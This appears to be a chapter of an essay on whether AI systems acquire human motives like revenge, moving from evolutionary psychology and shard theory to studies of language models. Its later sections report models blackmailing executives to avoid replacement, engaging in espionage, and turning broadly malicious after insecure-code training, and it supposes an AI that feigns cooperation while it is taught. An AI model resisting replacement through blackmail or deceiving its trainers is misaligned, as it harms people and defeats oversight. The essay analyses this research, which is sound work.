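Kaj Sotala (2010) raised a different objection in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, an essay on LessWrong. He drew on *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), in which Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argue that human evolution sped up after farming began, because farming created new conditions and larger populations produced more mutations for selection to act on. They accept that ten thousand years is too short for people to evolve a new complex adaptation, but point out that selection can weaken, strengthen or remove an existing one much faster. Dog breeds, for example, differ greatly in temperament, though breeders have not given any of them a new complex adaptation.

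Suppose one version of a gene gives its carriers 1 percent more children than other people have. In a simple model with 25-year generations, this version rises from 5 percent of the population to about 74 percent in 10,000 years. One such genetic change might be enough to shift the threshold for anger, but a complex adaptation needs many, most of which help only after earlier ones have spread.

Removing an adaptation is easy for a similar reason. Hundreds of genes may have to work together to build a mechanism for pity, but one broken gene could disable it. Yudkowsky allowed for such defects as exceptions, but if lacking pity were an advantage in some societies, selection could make the defect common. Recombination would not prevent this, because the defect involves only one gene. The argument for shared design therefore limits what new motives some people could have more than what motives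 they could lack.

Ancient DNA has since provided good evidence that selection continued after farming began. The preprint *Pervasive Findings of Directional Selection* (Akbari et al., 2024) compared the genes of 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia during the past 14,000 years with those of 6,510 living people. It identified 347 places in the genome where selection had changed how common a variant was, each with more than 99 percent confidence. Some shifts involved combinations of variants now associated with a lower risk of schizophrenia or higher scores on intelligence tests.

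These results support Cochran and Harpending on the pace of change, but they provide little evidence about values. Researchers measured the associations in modern societies, and a variant associated with more schooling today may have spread among early farmers because of some other effect. (Cochran and Harpending's claims about intelligence in particular ethnic groups are much more disputed, and Sotala's objection doesn't depend on them.) Most genetic variation lies within local groups, so an AI would find many of these differences between neighbours.

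Readers of Sotala's essay disagreed about whether it contradicted Yudkowsky. One thought it did, because Yudkowsky had said that minds had too little time to diverge. Another thought both were right and meant different things by "unity". On a scale that includes rocks and lizards, all humans are nearly identical, but people are very good at noticing small differences between each other.

The second reader was largely right about the biology, but which scale to use depends on the question. The wide scale is suited to asking whether an AI will be like a person, while the narrow one is better for asking whether one AI can satisfy everyone, because two people who are nearly identical compared with a lizard can still go to war.

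### Faces and feelings

As evidence of shared mental machinery, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay says that people in every known culture express joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. The claim comes from the American psychologist Paul Ekman. *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (Ekman and Friesen, 1971) reports the best-known test, conducted with the Fore people of New Guinea, many of whom had seen few outsiders. The researchers told each adult a short story, such as one about a person whose child has died, and asked which of three photographed faces fitted it. The Fore usually chose the face the researchers expected, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

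Choosing from three faces is easier than saying what a face means, because a person can reject two that clearly don't fit and pick the third without associating it with any particular emotion. Crivelli and colleagues (2016) found that people in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, tended to see anger and threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists reviewed the wider evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance, but also express the same emotions in many other ways. By Barrett's estimate, adults in Western cities scowl only about 30 percent of the time when angry. People also make the same face for different reasons, and may scowl because they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

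Later research found more common ground than this might suggest. For *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a computer program to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sporting events, and about 70 percent of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. The study didn't measure what people felt. The videos show public behaviour, often by people who knew they were being filmed, and the program learned its categories from human raters.

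These studies support a shared tendency rather than the fixed expressions Yudkowsky described. They also bear only indirectly on his hope for a common target, because what people get angry about matters more for an AI trying to serve everyone than how they show it. People could share all the psychological mechanisms of anger and still show it differently, or make the same angry face about different wrongs.

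### Universals and moral agreement

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown compiled evidence on what all cultures have in common, including jokes, marriage, promises, sexual jealousy and a distinction between right and wrong. Yudkowsky cited the book to show how much people take for granted about each other. The book is good evidence that cultures resemble each other more than many anthropologists had thought, but a universal custom is not necessarily an adaptation. People everywhere cook, for example, but they could have learned this from each other or worked it out for themselves because it is useful.

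Brown's list of human universals is only partly suitable as a goal for an AI, because it includes conflict and the tendency to favour one's own group. Yudkowsky tried to deal with this problem by distinguishing "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what they wish they were. That distinction depends on people's wishes about themselves, and Brown's list doesn't establish what those are.

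In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse give more direct evidence. They searched descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of 962 cases, the society regarded the behaviour as good. The agreement is impressive, but it concerns each behaviour on its own. People usually disagree when they have to choose between two good things, for instance when a man can help his brother only by cheating a stranger.

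*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Awad and colleagues, asked people to make such choices. Visitors to a website, from 233 countries and territories, made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should hit if it couldn't avoid killing someone. On the whole, they preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, China and several Muslim countries. The visitors had chosen to take part and were not typical of their countries, and the choices were artificial. Still, we would expect this pattern if people share a set of concerns but weigh them differently.

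### Shared motives and opposed values

People who share the same motives can still oppose each other if they weight those motives differently. Suppose Anna and Ben both value freedom and safety, and a proposed law would add 10 units of safety and take away 10 units of freedom. Anna gives freedom 55 percent of the weight and safety 45 percent, while Ben does the reverse. The law is then worth −1 to Anna and +1 to Ben. They already agree on every fact about the law, so more information won't resolve their disagreement. If a powerful AI could make the law's effects a thousand times larger, the law would be worth −1,000 to Anna and +1,000 to Ben.

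These differences can arise without genetic differences. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the mechanism for sexual jealousy adjusts to a person's circumstances. A man who is less attractive than his wife may become jealous on weaker evidence than other men. He and a more trusting husband could have the same mechanism and still want different rules about marriage.

Yudkowsky did consider such settings in 2001. He thought the AI should have a great deal of any ability that people regarded as good. If an ability's level mattered but was neither good nor bad, the AI could look at the whole range found in humanity. This works well for abilities such as reasoning, which nearly everyone would like more of, but less well for loyalty or forgiveness, because people's own settings influence which setting they think is best. Very loyal people may think everyone should be very loyal, while less loyal people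 may see the same trait as blind obedience.

One reader of the 2008 essay objected that shared human nature can't settle any moral dispute, because if a view were contrary to human nature, no human could hold it. This goes slightly too far, since someone may hold a view only because of a factual mistake, as Fred did about the boxes, and better information would then bring people closer together. But the objection does apply to disagreements that survive better information, and the recombination argument doesn't imply that these are few.

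Variation among people doesn't weaken the warning about human-like motives, but it makes a common goal for an AI harder to define, especially if the AI would shape the future in detail. Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to impose it fits this evidence well. People who differ quite a lot can agree that they don't want an AI to kill them, but they are much less likely to agree on how everyone should live.

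## Whether human motives are inherited or learned

Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would not want revenge starts from the claim that the human urge for revenge is an intricate inherited mechanism. But people may inherit only a few simple rewards, such as the taste of sugar or the comfort of being held, and learn all their more specific motives by living among other people. An AI with suitable rewards and company might then come to want similar things without anyone designing each want.

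Hardly anyone thinks human motives are entirely inherited or entirely learned. People learn, and something inherited must make learning possible. The dispute is about how much people inherit and how specific it is.

### What a general learner could not learn

The case for detailed inheritance is modelled on an argument from linguistics. Until the 1950s, many psychologists thought children learned to speak by the same general process of response and reward that teaches a rat to press a lever. Noam Chomsky described English speakers' knowledge as a set of grammatical rules and argued that this process could not produce such knowledge, so children must have a specialised system for acquiring language. In *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) apply the same kind of test to motives, asking whether a mind with no built-in preferences could learn to act in ways that spread its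 genes.

Suppose a mind had only the rule "have as many grandchildren as possible" and had to choose between eating fruit and eating faeces. If it eats fruit and has six grandchildren, it still doesn't know whether eating faeces would have given it eight. It could watch what other people eat, but their lives differ in many other ways, and the results take two generations to arrive. It could avoid whatever smells bad, but nothing smells bad in itself, so a mind that dislikes the smell already has an inherited preference. The rule is also too slow. When a tiger charges, nobody has time to estimate how running, singing or doing a cartwheel would affect the number of their grandchildren.

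The deeper problem is that what counts as a mistake depends on the situation. Having sex with a close relative is a mistake, but so, usually, is refusing to help one in need. During a contagious illness, going near relatives at all is a mistake. No single signal marks the error in all these cases, so people can't learn what to do by trial and error. Cosmides and Tooby compare the general rule to "love thy neighbour", which doesn't specify what a man owes when his neighbour's ox falls into his pit. The Talmud gives rules for particular situations like this, and they think the mind must likewise have specialised procedures for food, mates, relatives and predators.

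Tooby and Cosmides don't accept "people learn it" as a rival explanation, because learning itself needs explaining. Their example is the theory that girls learn how to behave as girls by watching their parents. A girl watches both parents, so something must lead her to copy her mother rather than her father. They conclude that the theory assumes a rather sophisticated inherited mechanism, which compares how often each parent does something and imitates the mother. The girl must have some mechanism, but it could be less specialised than this. If she enjoys approval, she might learn from other people's reactions whom to copy.

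The argument about grandchildren has a similar limit. It is decisive against a mind guided only by the number of its descendants, but a mind with a few built-in signals, such as sweetness, nausea, pain and loneliness, has plenty to learn from. Cosmides and Tooby would say that such a mind already has specialised content, since they count even a dislike of a smell as specialised. Their argument therefore shows that people inherit some particular preferences, but not how many, or whether a desire for revenge is among them.

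Cosmides and Tooby also cited the experience of AI researchers, who had found that a program could learn almost nothing about a subject unless its programmers first gave it a detailed model of that subject. This evidence is weaker now, because neural networks have since learned to recognise objects and write prose from examples, without any such model. But the networks' designers still had to choose what would count as an error, which fits the narrower point that a learner needs some standard of success before it starts.

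### Modules and their critics

By 2000, Tooby and Cosmides estimated that the mind contains "hundreds or thousands" of specialised modules, each with inherited knowledge of its own subject. The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, argues that they confuse the solution to a problem with the mechanism that finds it. Tooby and Cosmides had pointed out that a woman who chose a mate by the taste preferences she used for food would choose a very strange mate. Buller replies that one general mechanism can give different answers to different questions. A girl who learns by imitation may copy her parents in picking plump, juicy peaches and later copy how other women choose men, without judging men by the standards she uses for peaches.

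Cosmides and Tooby had already objected that imitation is useless unless the people being copied have solved the problem. A culture could build up good solutions over many generations, as it does in cooking. But animals were choosing food and mates long before any of them had a culture of this kind, so imitation can't be the whole explanation, and Buller doesn't claim that it is.

Buller bases his own account on how brains grow. Genes first guide a young brain to produce a great many cells and connections. The brain then loses many of them and keeps those that receive the strongest signals, mainly from the senses. Buller concludes that an adult brain's specialised circuits come mostly from experience, and that people inherit the ability to form them. He compares this to the immune system, where people inherit a way of making antibodies rather than a separate antibody for every disease.

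Buller does allow for a few inherited biases in learning. Cosmides and Tooby had cited newborns' interest in face-like patterns as evidence of a specialised circuit. Buller says that infants are just as interested in any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and that they only gradually become good at recognising real faces. An adult brain that developed this way would look much like one that had inherited a face module.

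He goes too far when he concludes that natural selection has not shaped the adult circuits. If a bias towards three blobs reliably leads to face recognition in any child who grows up among people, selection can favour the bias for that result. But his account could still make an AI designer's job much easier, because an interest in three blobs is far simpler to build than the ability to recognise a face. If affection and anger had equally simple beginnings, a designer might need to supply only those and the right surroundings.

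The best-known evidence for a module concerns cheating. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and say which ones they must turn over to test a rule. If the rule is "if a card has an R on one side, it has a 2 on the other", and the cards show R, J, 2 and 8, the right answer is R and 8. Buller cites studies in which about 4 percent of people got this right. When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19, and each card showed a person's drink or age, 73 percent correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

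Cosmides attributed the difference to an inherited mechanism for catching people who take a benefit they aren't entitled to. To test this, she described a fictional island where only married men, who have tattooed faces, may eat an aphrodisiac root. Most people checked the man eating the root and the man without a tattoo. They made the same choice even when she reversed the rule's wording, which made that answer logically wrong.

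Buller denies that results like these are good evidence of a module. One reason for doubt is that the two kinds of puzzle involve different tasks. With the letters and numbers, people check whether a statement is true, while with the bar and the island they check whether someone has broken a rule, and people might be better at checking rules of any kind. The experiments also concern reasoning rather than motives, and a person or a machine could be very quick to notice cheats without wishing to punish them.

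The philosopher John Dupré looks at motives more directly in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Sex and Gender*, a chapter of his 2001 book. The psychologist David Buss had found that women valued wealth in a partner about twice as highly as men did, and explained this by the needs of ancestral mothers. Dupré points out that women in most societies have less money than men and often expect to depend on a husband's, so they would have reason to give such answers even without an inherited interest in rich men. He also notes that men care less about marrying a virgin than they used to, and care more about it in Texas than in California.

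How motives vary with local conditions is poor evidence on whether they are inherited or learned. Inherited mechanisms may well adjust to those conditions, as Tooby and Cosmides suggest for jealousy, but a general learner would adjust to them too.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the dispute without taking a side. In *Can Evolution Explain How the Mind Works*, Mitchell (1999) says that the idea of specialised modules has some support from psychology and neuroscience but is "far from being generally accepted". She mainly criticises both sides for offering explanations that they cannot properly test. For example, the psychologist Steven Pinker compares strong emotions to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which deters an attack because nobody can stop it once it starts. Mitchell finds such hypotheses plausible and even elegant, but nobody knows what brain structures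 produce these emotions or how far selection could shape them. She also criticises the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that most mental abilities might be side effects of having a large brain, because he had no evidence for this either.

Despite advances in genetics since 1999, nobody has traced the human desire for revenge to a particular set of genes. Yudkowsky's premise that this desire is a complex adaptation remains reasonable but unproven.

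### Teaching an AI right and wrong

AI researchers had a similar argument. Ben Goertzel, who was designing the AI system Novamente, praised *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI would not develop human morals by itself. Human cultures differ widely in their moral rules even though people share the same biology, so he saw no reason to expect a machine to arrive at any of these rules. But in an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) proposed relying much more on experience to give an AI human morals.

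Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of a component called the PleasureNode. Goertzel's team could make the PleasureNode respond to new patterns or to variety, because a program can measure these mathematically from the start. They couldn't make it respond to human happiness, because a new system has no concept of happiness. Once the system had formed the concept, it would be spread across many parts of the network, so programmers would struggle to find it, and connecting the concept to the PleasureNode might change it. So Goertzel suggested that teachers should trigger the system's pleasure whenever it was with living things or happy people, until it learned to value them.

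He didn't expect this to work on a blank mind. Humans inherit a lot of equipment for reading faces, and he thought teaching would be much more likely to succeed if the AI could also recognise signs of emotion. His team had found, too, that early prototypes needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy. A young system has to avoid using up all its memory long before it can work out why doing so would be bad for anyone. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to treat looking after itself as a subgoal, and this experience suggests that a simple AI may not be able to. (Goertzel thought designers might be able to remove the goal later.)

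Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which values would survive when an AI rewrote itself. Goertzel expected very general values to last longer than specific ones such as kindness to humans, so he wanted the general ones at the top of the system. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied that goals tend to concern things of medium generality, which are easy to picture and act on. He thought even abstract goals could remain stable if the AI kept getting feedback, even if only from a programmer pressing a yes or no button. Neither man could test his view, and Goertzel called his own ideas speculation.

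Yudkowsky also expected an AI to learn from its programmers what was friendly, but he doubted that good behaviour during the lessons would show what it had learned. In a later exchange with Goertzel, he imagined a programmer who teaches a completely selfish AI that cooperation pays. The lessons seem to go well, and the programmer sees nothing in the AI's behaviour to suggest that it will stop cooperating once it no longer needs people.

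### The lever without the ship

People often suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI would turn out well if kind parents raised it. In 2008 he called this the "detached lever fallacy", comparing it to watching aliens make their ship vanish by pulling a lever, then prying the lever off the bridge and expecting it to work by itself. The detached lever does nothing because it only controlled machinery elsewhere in the ship. Similarly, he argued, kind treatment makes children kinder because it acts on machinery they already have.

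He added that a response that depends on the environment usually takes more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs a way to detect cold as well as a way to grow fur. Similarly, a child who becomes gentle in a gentle home and hard in a cruel one needs the capacity for both and a way to tell which kind of home it is in. A mind that responded to its upbringing as a child does could therefore be more complicated than one that was kind from the start.

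This is a good reply to anyone who thinks affection alone would improve a computer program. It is less effective against Goertzel, who planned to supply a source of pleasure and suitable senses as well as teachers. The comparison with fur also assumes that each response needs its own equipment, whereas a general learner can use the same equipment for many responses. For example, people carry umbrellas when it looks like rain without having specific genes for doing so. Yudkowsky was right that an AI would need something inside it for an upbringing to act on, but how much it would need depends on how children learn to be kind.

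### Fears that genes can't specify

Twenty years after Goertzel worried about finding a learned concept inside a machine, Alex Turner raised the same difficulty about the human brain in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Turner notes that researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network. A child also has to learn the concept of death, and it probably won't form at the same place in every brain. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes the person afraid. Turner concludes that genes can't directly build in many human values and biases.

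The wiring of the blink reflex can develop in the same way in every baby, without any learning. A desire for banknotes is at the other extreme, since nobody is born with it but a great many adults have it. Turner thinks more human desires resemble the desire for banknotes than people suppose.

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, developed this idea into shard theory, borrowing heavily from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's account of the brain. In their view, genes supply a general ability to learn and some fairly simple rewards, and values form during life from whatever earns those rewards. A baby who happens to taste juice gets a reward from the sugar, which strengthens whatever led her to drink it. At first this may only make her reach for juice when it is close by. Later she learns where the juice is kept and makes plans to get it. By then, she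 has a lasting desire for juice that influences her only in some situations. Turner and Pope call such an influence a shard and think a person's values are made up of many shards.

If this is right, people inherit much less than their adult desires suggest. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, guessed that describing the inherited rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. He pointed out that people have only about 25,000 genes, far fewer than the connections in their brains.

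This makes human-like motives easier to build, but they are still unlikely to appear by accident, because a programmer wouldn't happen to write a mechanism that takes thousands of lines to describe. The rewards that matter most to AI designers are those that lead people to care about each other, and these are among the hardest to explain. Turner was puzzled about how people come to care about others if genes can't build a circuit that rewards thoughts about people.

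In his critique, *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that Turner's reasoning would make all complex adaptations impossible. Spines evolved because genetic variants that built slightly better ones spread, without anything copying the design of a finished spine back into the genes. Defenders of shard theory replied that Miller was talking about evolution, while Turner was talking about development. They agreed that selection can favour people who fear death, but asked what the favoured genes build. A spine forms in the same position in every embryo, but a learned idea may not form in the same place in every brain.

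In the discussion that followed, Miller pointed out that jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. He thought their bodies contain a fear of death in a very real sense, although the spiders need no concept of death. Turner didn't dispute this. He imagined a frog that learns from experience that a certain kind of current is deadly, although the current doesn't look or feel dangerous. Selection might be unable to give frogs an inborn fear of it, because there would be no sensation for genes to link the fear to. An observer would see only the fears that frogs had evolved and wouldn't notice that this one was missing. By the end, Turner thought he and Miller agreed on most points.

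Cosmides and Tooby had already described one way for genes to influence feelings about something learned. An animal may avoid mating with its relatives by treating whoever it grew up with as a relative. This doesn't require genes to locate the concept of a sister in the brain, because growing up together is a cue that usually identifies sisters. So "inaccessible" is too strong if it means that genes can't shape how people feel about the things they learn about. A desire for revenge could similarly come from a response to pain that another person causes, without any inherited concept of an enemy.

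### What twin studies can show

Miller also argues from the heritability of people's values. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who have almost the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. In the simplest version, they subtract the fraternal twins' correlation from the identical twins' and double the result. If identical twins' scores for some value correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3, the value's heritability is 2 × 0.2, or 40 percent. A 2015 review of fifty years of twin studies by Tinca Polderman and colleagues found an average heritability of 49 percent across nearly 18,000 human traits. Estimates for personality and political attitudes are often not far below that.

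Such figures are strong evidence against the idea that people's values depend only on their upbringing, but they don't show that each value has its own inherited mechanism. Suppose a girl is born enjoying approval slightly more than another girl with the same general ability to learn. She would probably grow up to care more about her reputation, and so would her identical twin. Concern for reputation would then be heritable, even though both twins had learned it. Similarly, whether someone is a Catholic or a Hindu depends overwhelmingly on family and country, but how devout they are as adults is partly heritable.

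Heritability is also an awkward measure for Miller's side because complex adaptations are inherited but should not be very heritable, since nearly everyone has them. High heritability is therefore compatible with both shard theory, in which people inherit slightly different rewards, and the older theory, in which they inherit slightly different settings of the same detailed mechanisms. To choose between these theories, researchers would need to know how the brain develops a particular value, which comparing twins' scores can't show.

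### Evolution or a lifetime as the model for training

In 2023 Pope applied this view of human learning to the comparison between AI training and natural selection, which had led Yudkowsky and others to expect AIs with motives that nobody intended. Pope thought they had chosen the wrong comparison, because training a neural network resembles what happens to a brain during one person's life more than what happens to a species:

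| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Numerical weights |
| What guides the change | Success in reproducing | Surprise, pleasure and pain | Prediction errors and rewards |
| What it directly produces | A brain that can learn | Beliefs and desires | Behaviour, and perhaps something like beliefs and desires |

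One of his examples was ice cream. Modern people like it because they eat it and find it rewarding. Our ancestors had no desire for it, so this is not a case of evolution training people to want nutritious food and people then wanting the wrong thing in a new environment. The closest equivalent in AI would be a system that is rewarded for doing something and then wants to do it again, which is unsurprising. Developers could try to prevent this by not rewarding what they don't want.

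Pope also questioned whether the history of our species is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to outpace its makers' control. Selection changes genes only once a generation, while each brain learns all the time. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Humans became much more capable once they could pass on what they had learned, and genetic evolution was far too slow to keep up. AI developers adjust what the system itself has learned and can keep the result, so Pope saw no similar loss of learning that, once fixed, would cause a sudden jump in ability.

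He makes a good case that a lifetime is the closer comparison, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. Parents who punish lying sometimes raise children who are careful not to get caught. People also become addicted to things nobody meant them to want. Human children usually learn to care about others with the help of rewards that natural selection shaped over millions of years, whereas an AI has only the rewards its developers choose. If those rewards leave out whatever makes children respond to kindness, bringing the AI up well may not make it kind.

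Byrnes accepted much of Pope's criticism in a 2025 review of the debate. He agreed that evolution isn't the closest comparison for advanced AI, but thought a similar danger remained if an AI kept learning on its own after training, as a scientist does. Such an AI could discover ideas and options its developers never considered, and the motives it learned in training might not lead it to use them safely. In the same year, Yudkowsky and Soares still used evolution as their main comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Language models differ from both species and children, however, because they start by learning to predict billions of pages of people's writing.

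## Whether systems trained on human text acquire human motives

In a 2001 footnote, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might imitate human writing and hit back when punched, since internet archives contain thousands, if not millions, of hints that people do this. He added that such an AI would be dangerous because it would have little sense of which response fitted the situation. Instead of returning the punch, it might try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of no longer loving it.

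His main argument was about a program that people design and write themselves. Companies now build their leading AI systems by first training them to predict human writing, so these systems start with the copying that he put in a footnote.

### How prediction brings in human motives

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it processes a vast collection of books, news articles and web forums and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the average penalty.

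Suppose that in stories where one man punches another, the victim hits back 40 percent of the time. A model that gives hitting back a 40 percent chance receives an average penalty of 0.67, compared with 1.85 if it gives only a 1 percent chance. Training therefore pushes the model to predict revenge as often as people write about it, whether or not revenge makes sense.

Good predictions also require some grasp of what people want. Three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give an example in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). A model that had only been pre-trained completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of David's ambition and of what Linda doesn't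 know.

In the next stage, post-training, developers give the model conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they like. Marks and colleagues, building on several earlier writers, think that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who use an AI assistant are dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

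Yudkowsky's premise that complex design needs a cause still holds. But he also assumed that nothing in the process of making an AI would cause it to have human motives, and training on human text may do so. The text records the behaviour of people whose anger has been finely adjusted by natural selection or upbringing, and a model has to reproduce much of that adjustment to predict the text well. Developers don't have to recreate the selection pressures behind human anger, which Yudkowsky said anyone breeding AIs would have to do.

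Predicting revenge is still different from wanting it, just as understanding human values is different from caring about them. The difference matters less in practice if a system acts by predicting what its character would do next. If a company connects such a system to an email account and the system predicts that its character would send a threat, it sends the threat.

Post-training could in principle replace the human characters with something new. Marks and colleagues doubt that it usually does. They expect training to reuse the machinery for simulating people because that is simpler than building another way of pursuing goals, and they compare this to the evolution of vertebrate forelimbs, in which one set of bones became adapted to many purposes. But programs have learned by trial and error, without seeing any human games, to play chess and Go better than any human. A long enough period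 of trial and error might likewise give a language model aims that it didn't get from text.

### Three reasons an AI might hit back

Suppose that an AI assistant does retaliate against someone. It may be imitating a character who would retaliate. It may be retaliating as a subgoal, because it predicts that this will help with something else. Or it may have a lasting motive, a wish for revenge that it carries from one situation to the next. These explanations lead to different predictions:

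| Explanation | If retaliation would achieve nothing | If the AI is playing a gentle character |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | It retaliates if the character would | It doesn't retaliate |
| Subgoal | It doesn't retaliate | It retaliates if that would help |
| Lasting motive | It retaliates anyway | It still tends to retaliate |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since training may fix an imitated character so firmly that the character's motives last. Experimenters learn most by changing the character or the payoff and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

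### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it surprised them because nothing in the code mentioned harming anyone.

Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would slip security flaws into somebody's program. A malicious person would do so far more often than a decent one, so each example is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. Some invented numbers show how fast such evidence can build up. Suppose that the model starts by giving a 1 percent chance to the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious character would write flawed code half the time and a decent one only once in 200 times. One example raises the chance of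 malice to about 50 percent, and a second raises it to 99 percent. (Real training isn't this tidy, and Marks and colleagues think it would be too strong to treat all of it as a change in probabilities.)

The best evidence for this explanation is that when the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the model still learns to write it but doesn't become broadly malicious. A helpful person would also write insecure code when asked, so the examples no longer suggest bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

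Researchers have found signs of these characters inside the models too. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". The pattern grew stronger in models that had become misaligned, and the researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening it. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control other character traits.

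The misalignment appears much more on some questions than on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would produce misaligned answers. This suggests that the training drew on associations the model already had.

Imitation explains these results best. It is hard to think of a goal that would be served by both flawed code and talk of world domination, and a subgoal shouldn't disappear because the user has asked for the flaws. A lasting motive is harder to rule out, because the change in character carries over to unrelated conversations. But the tests consist largely of questions, and an answer expressing a wish to rule the world may not predict what the model would do if it had the chance.

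### Models facing replacement

In tests that Anthropic published as a study of "agentic misalignment", Lynch and colleagues let models act in simulated companies where the models faced replacement or the company's plans conflicted with their goals. Models from every major developer they tested resorted to blackmail in at least some cases. According to Anthropic's report, as reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models also engaged in corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests when it wrote the report.

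Anthropic concluded that the models resorted to blackmail through deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. That finding is consistent with three explanations. The models may have treated survival as a subgoal, since a model can't pursue its assigned goal, or almost any other, after someone replaces it. They may have been imitating fiction. A machine that learns it will be destroyed, and learns a secret about the man responsible, is in a situation familiar from thrillers, and a character in that situation would also reason strategically. Or the models may have had a lasting desire to survive, which would produce the same blackmail.

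The basic test can't separate these explanations because it supplies a goal, a threat and a dramatic plot all at once. An experimenter could vary them one at a time, for example by assuring the model that its replacement will pursue exactly the same goal. This should remove most of the reason for blackmail if the model seeks survival only as a means to its goal, but not if it values survival for its own sake or is acting out a story about a desperate machine.

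### Desperation, calm and anger

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, went further by changing a model's internal activity while it was deciding what to do. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a distinctive pattern for each one. These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentions taking a painkiller for back pain, the patterns vary with the dose.

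The team then used a version of the blackmail test in which the model reads company emails showing that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. *Anthropic Discovers AI Models Have Functional Emotions That Drive Behavior* (Bishop, 2026), a news report, gives the normal rate of blackmail as 22 percent. Adding the "desperate" pattern at about 5 percent of the usual size of the model's activity raised the rate to 72 percent. Subtracting the same amount of "calm" raised it to 66 percent. Adding calm or subtracting desperation reduced it to zero.

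These results are difficult to explain if blackmail is purely a calculated subgoal. The threat and the benefits of blackmail were the same whether the model was calm or desperate, yet its choice changed almost completely. But desperation might have affected the calculation by making the danger look more urgent. When the researchers reduced the model's nervousness, it also blackmailed more often, and it reasoned about it coolly, with few moral doubts.

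Anger produced the result closest to Yudkowsky's example of the punched AI. A small amount of the "angry" pattern made blackmail more common, but a larger amount made it less common because it disrupted the model's planning. In one run, the model told the whole company about the affair and wrote "Let him BURN," so it could no longer use the secret to save itself. An AI that treated retaliation only as a subgoal would have kept the secret, but a furious person might well have revealed it too.

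The researchers induced the anger themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model would seek revenge without their intervention. It does show that the model has a working mechanism for something like revenge, and Sofroniew and colleagues think the model inherited most of its emotion patterns from pre-training. Yudkowsky was right that such a mechanism wouldn't appear in source code by itself, but this model acquired one by learning to predict people, without anyone programming it in.

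The team found no sign of a lasting mood. Each pattern tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and it responds in the same way whether that emotion belongs to a user, a fictional character or the Assistant. The model can use the earlier text to track the Assistant's reactions, so it could act out a grudge for the length of a conversation. To act one out for longer, it would need a record to read or a disposition that training had fixed in its weights.

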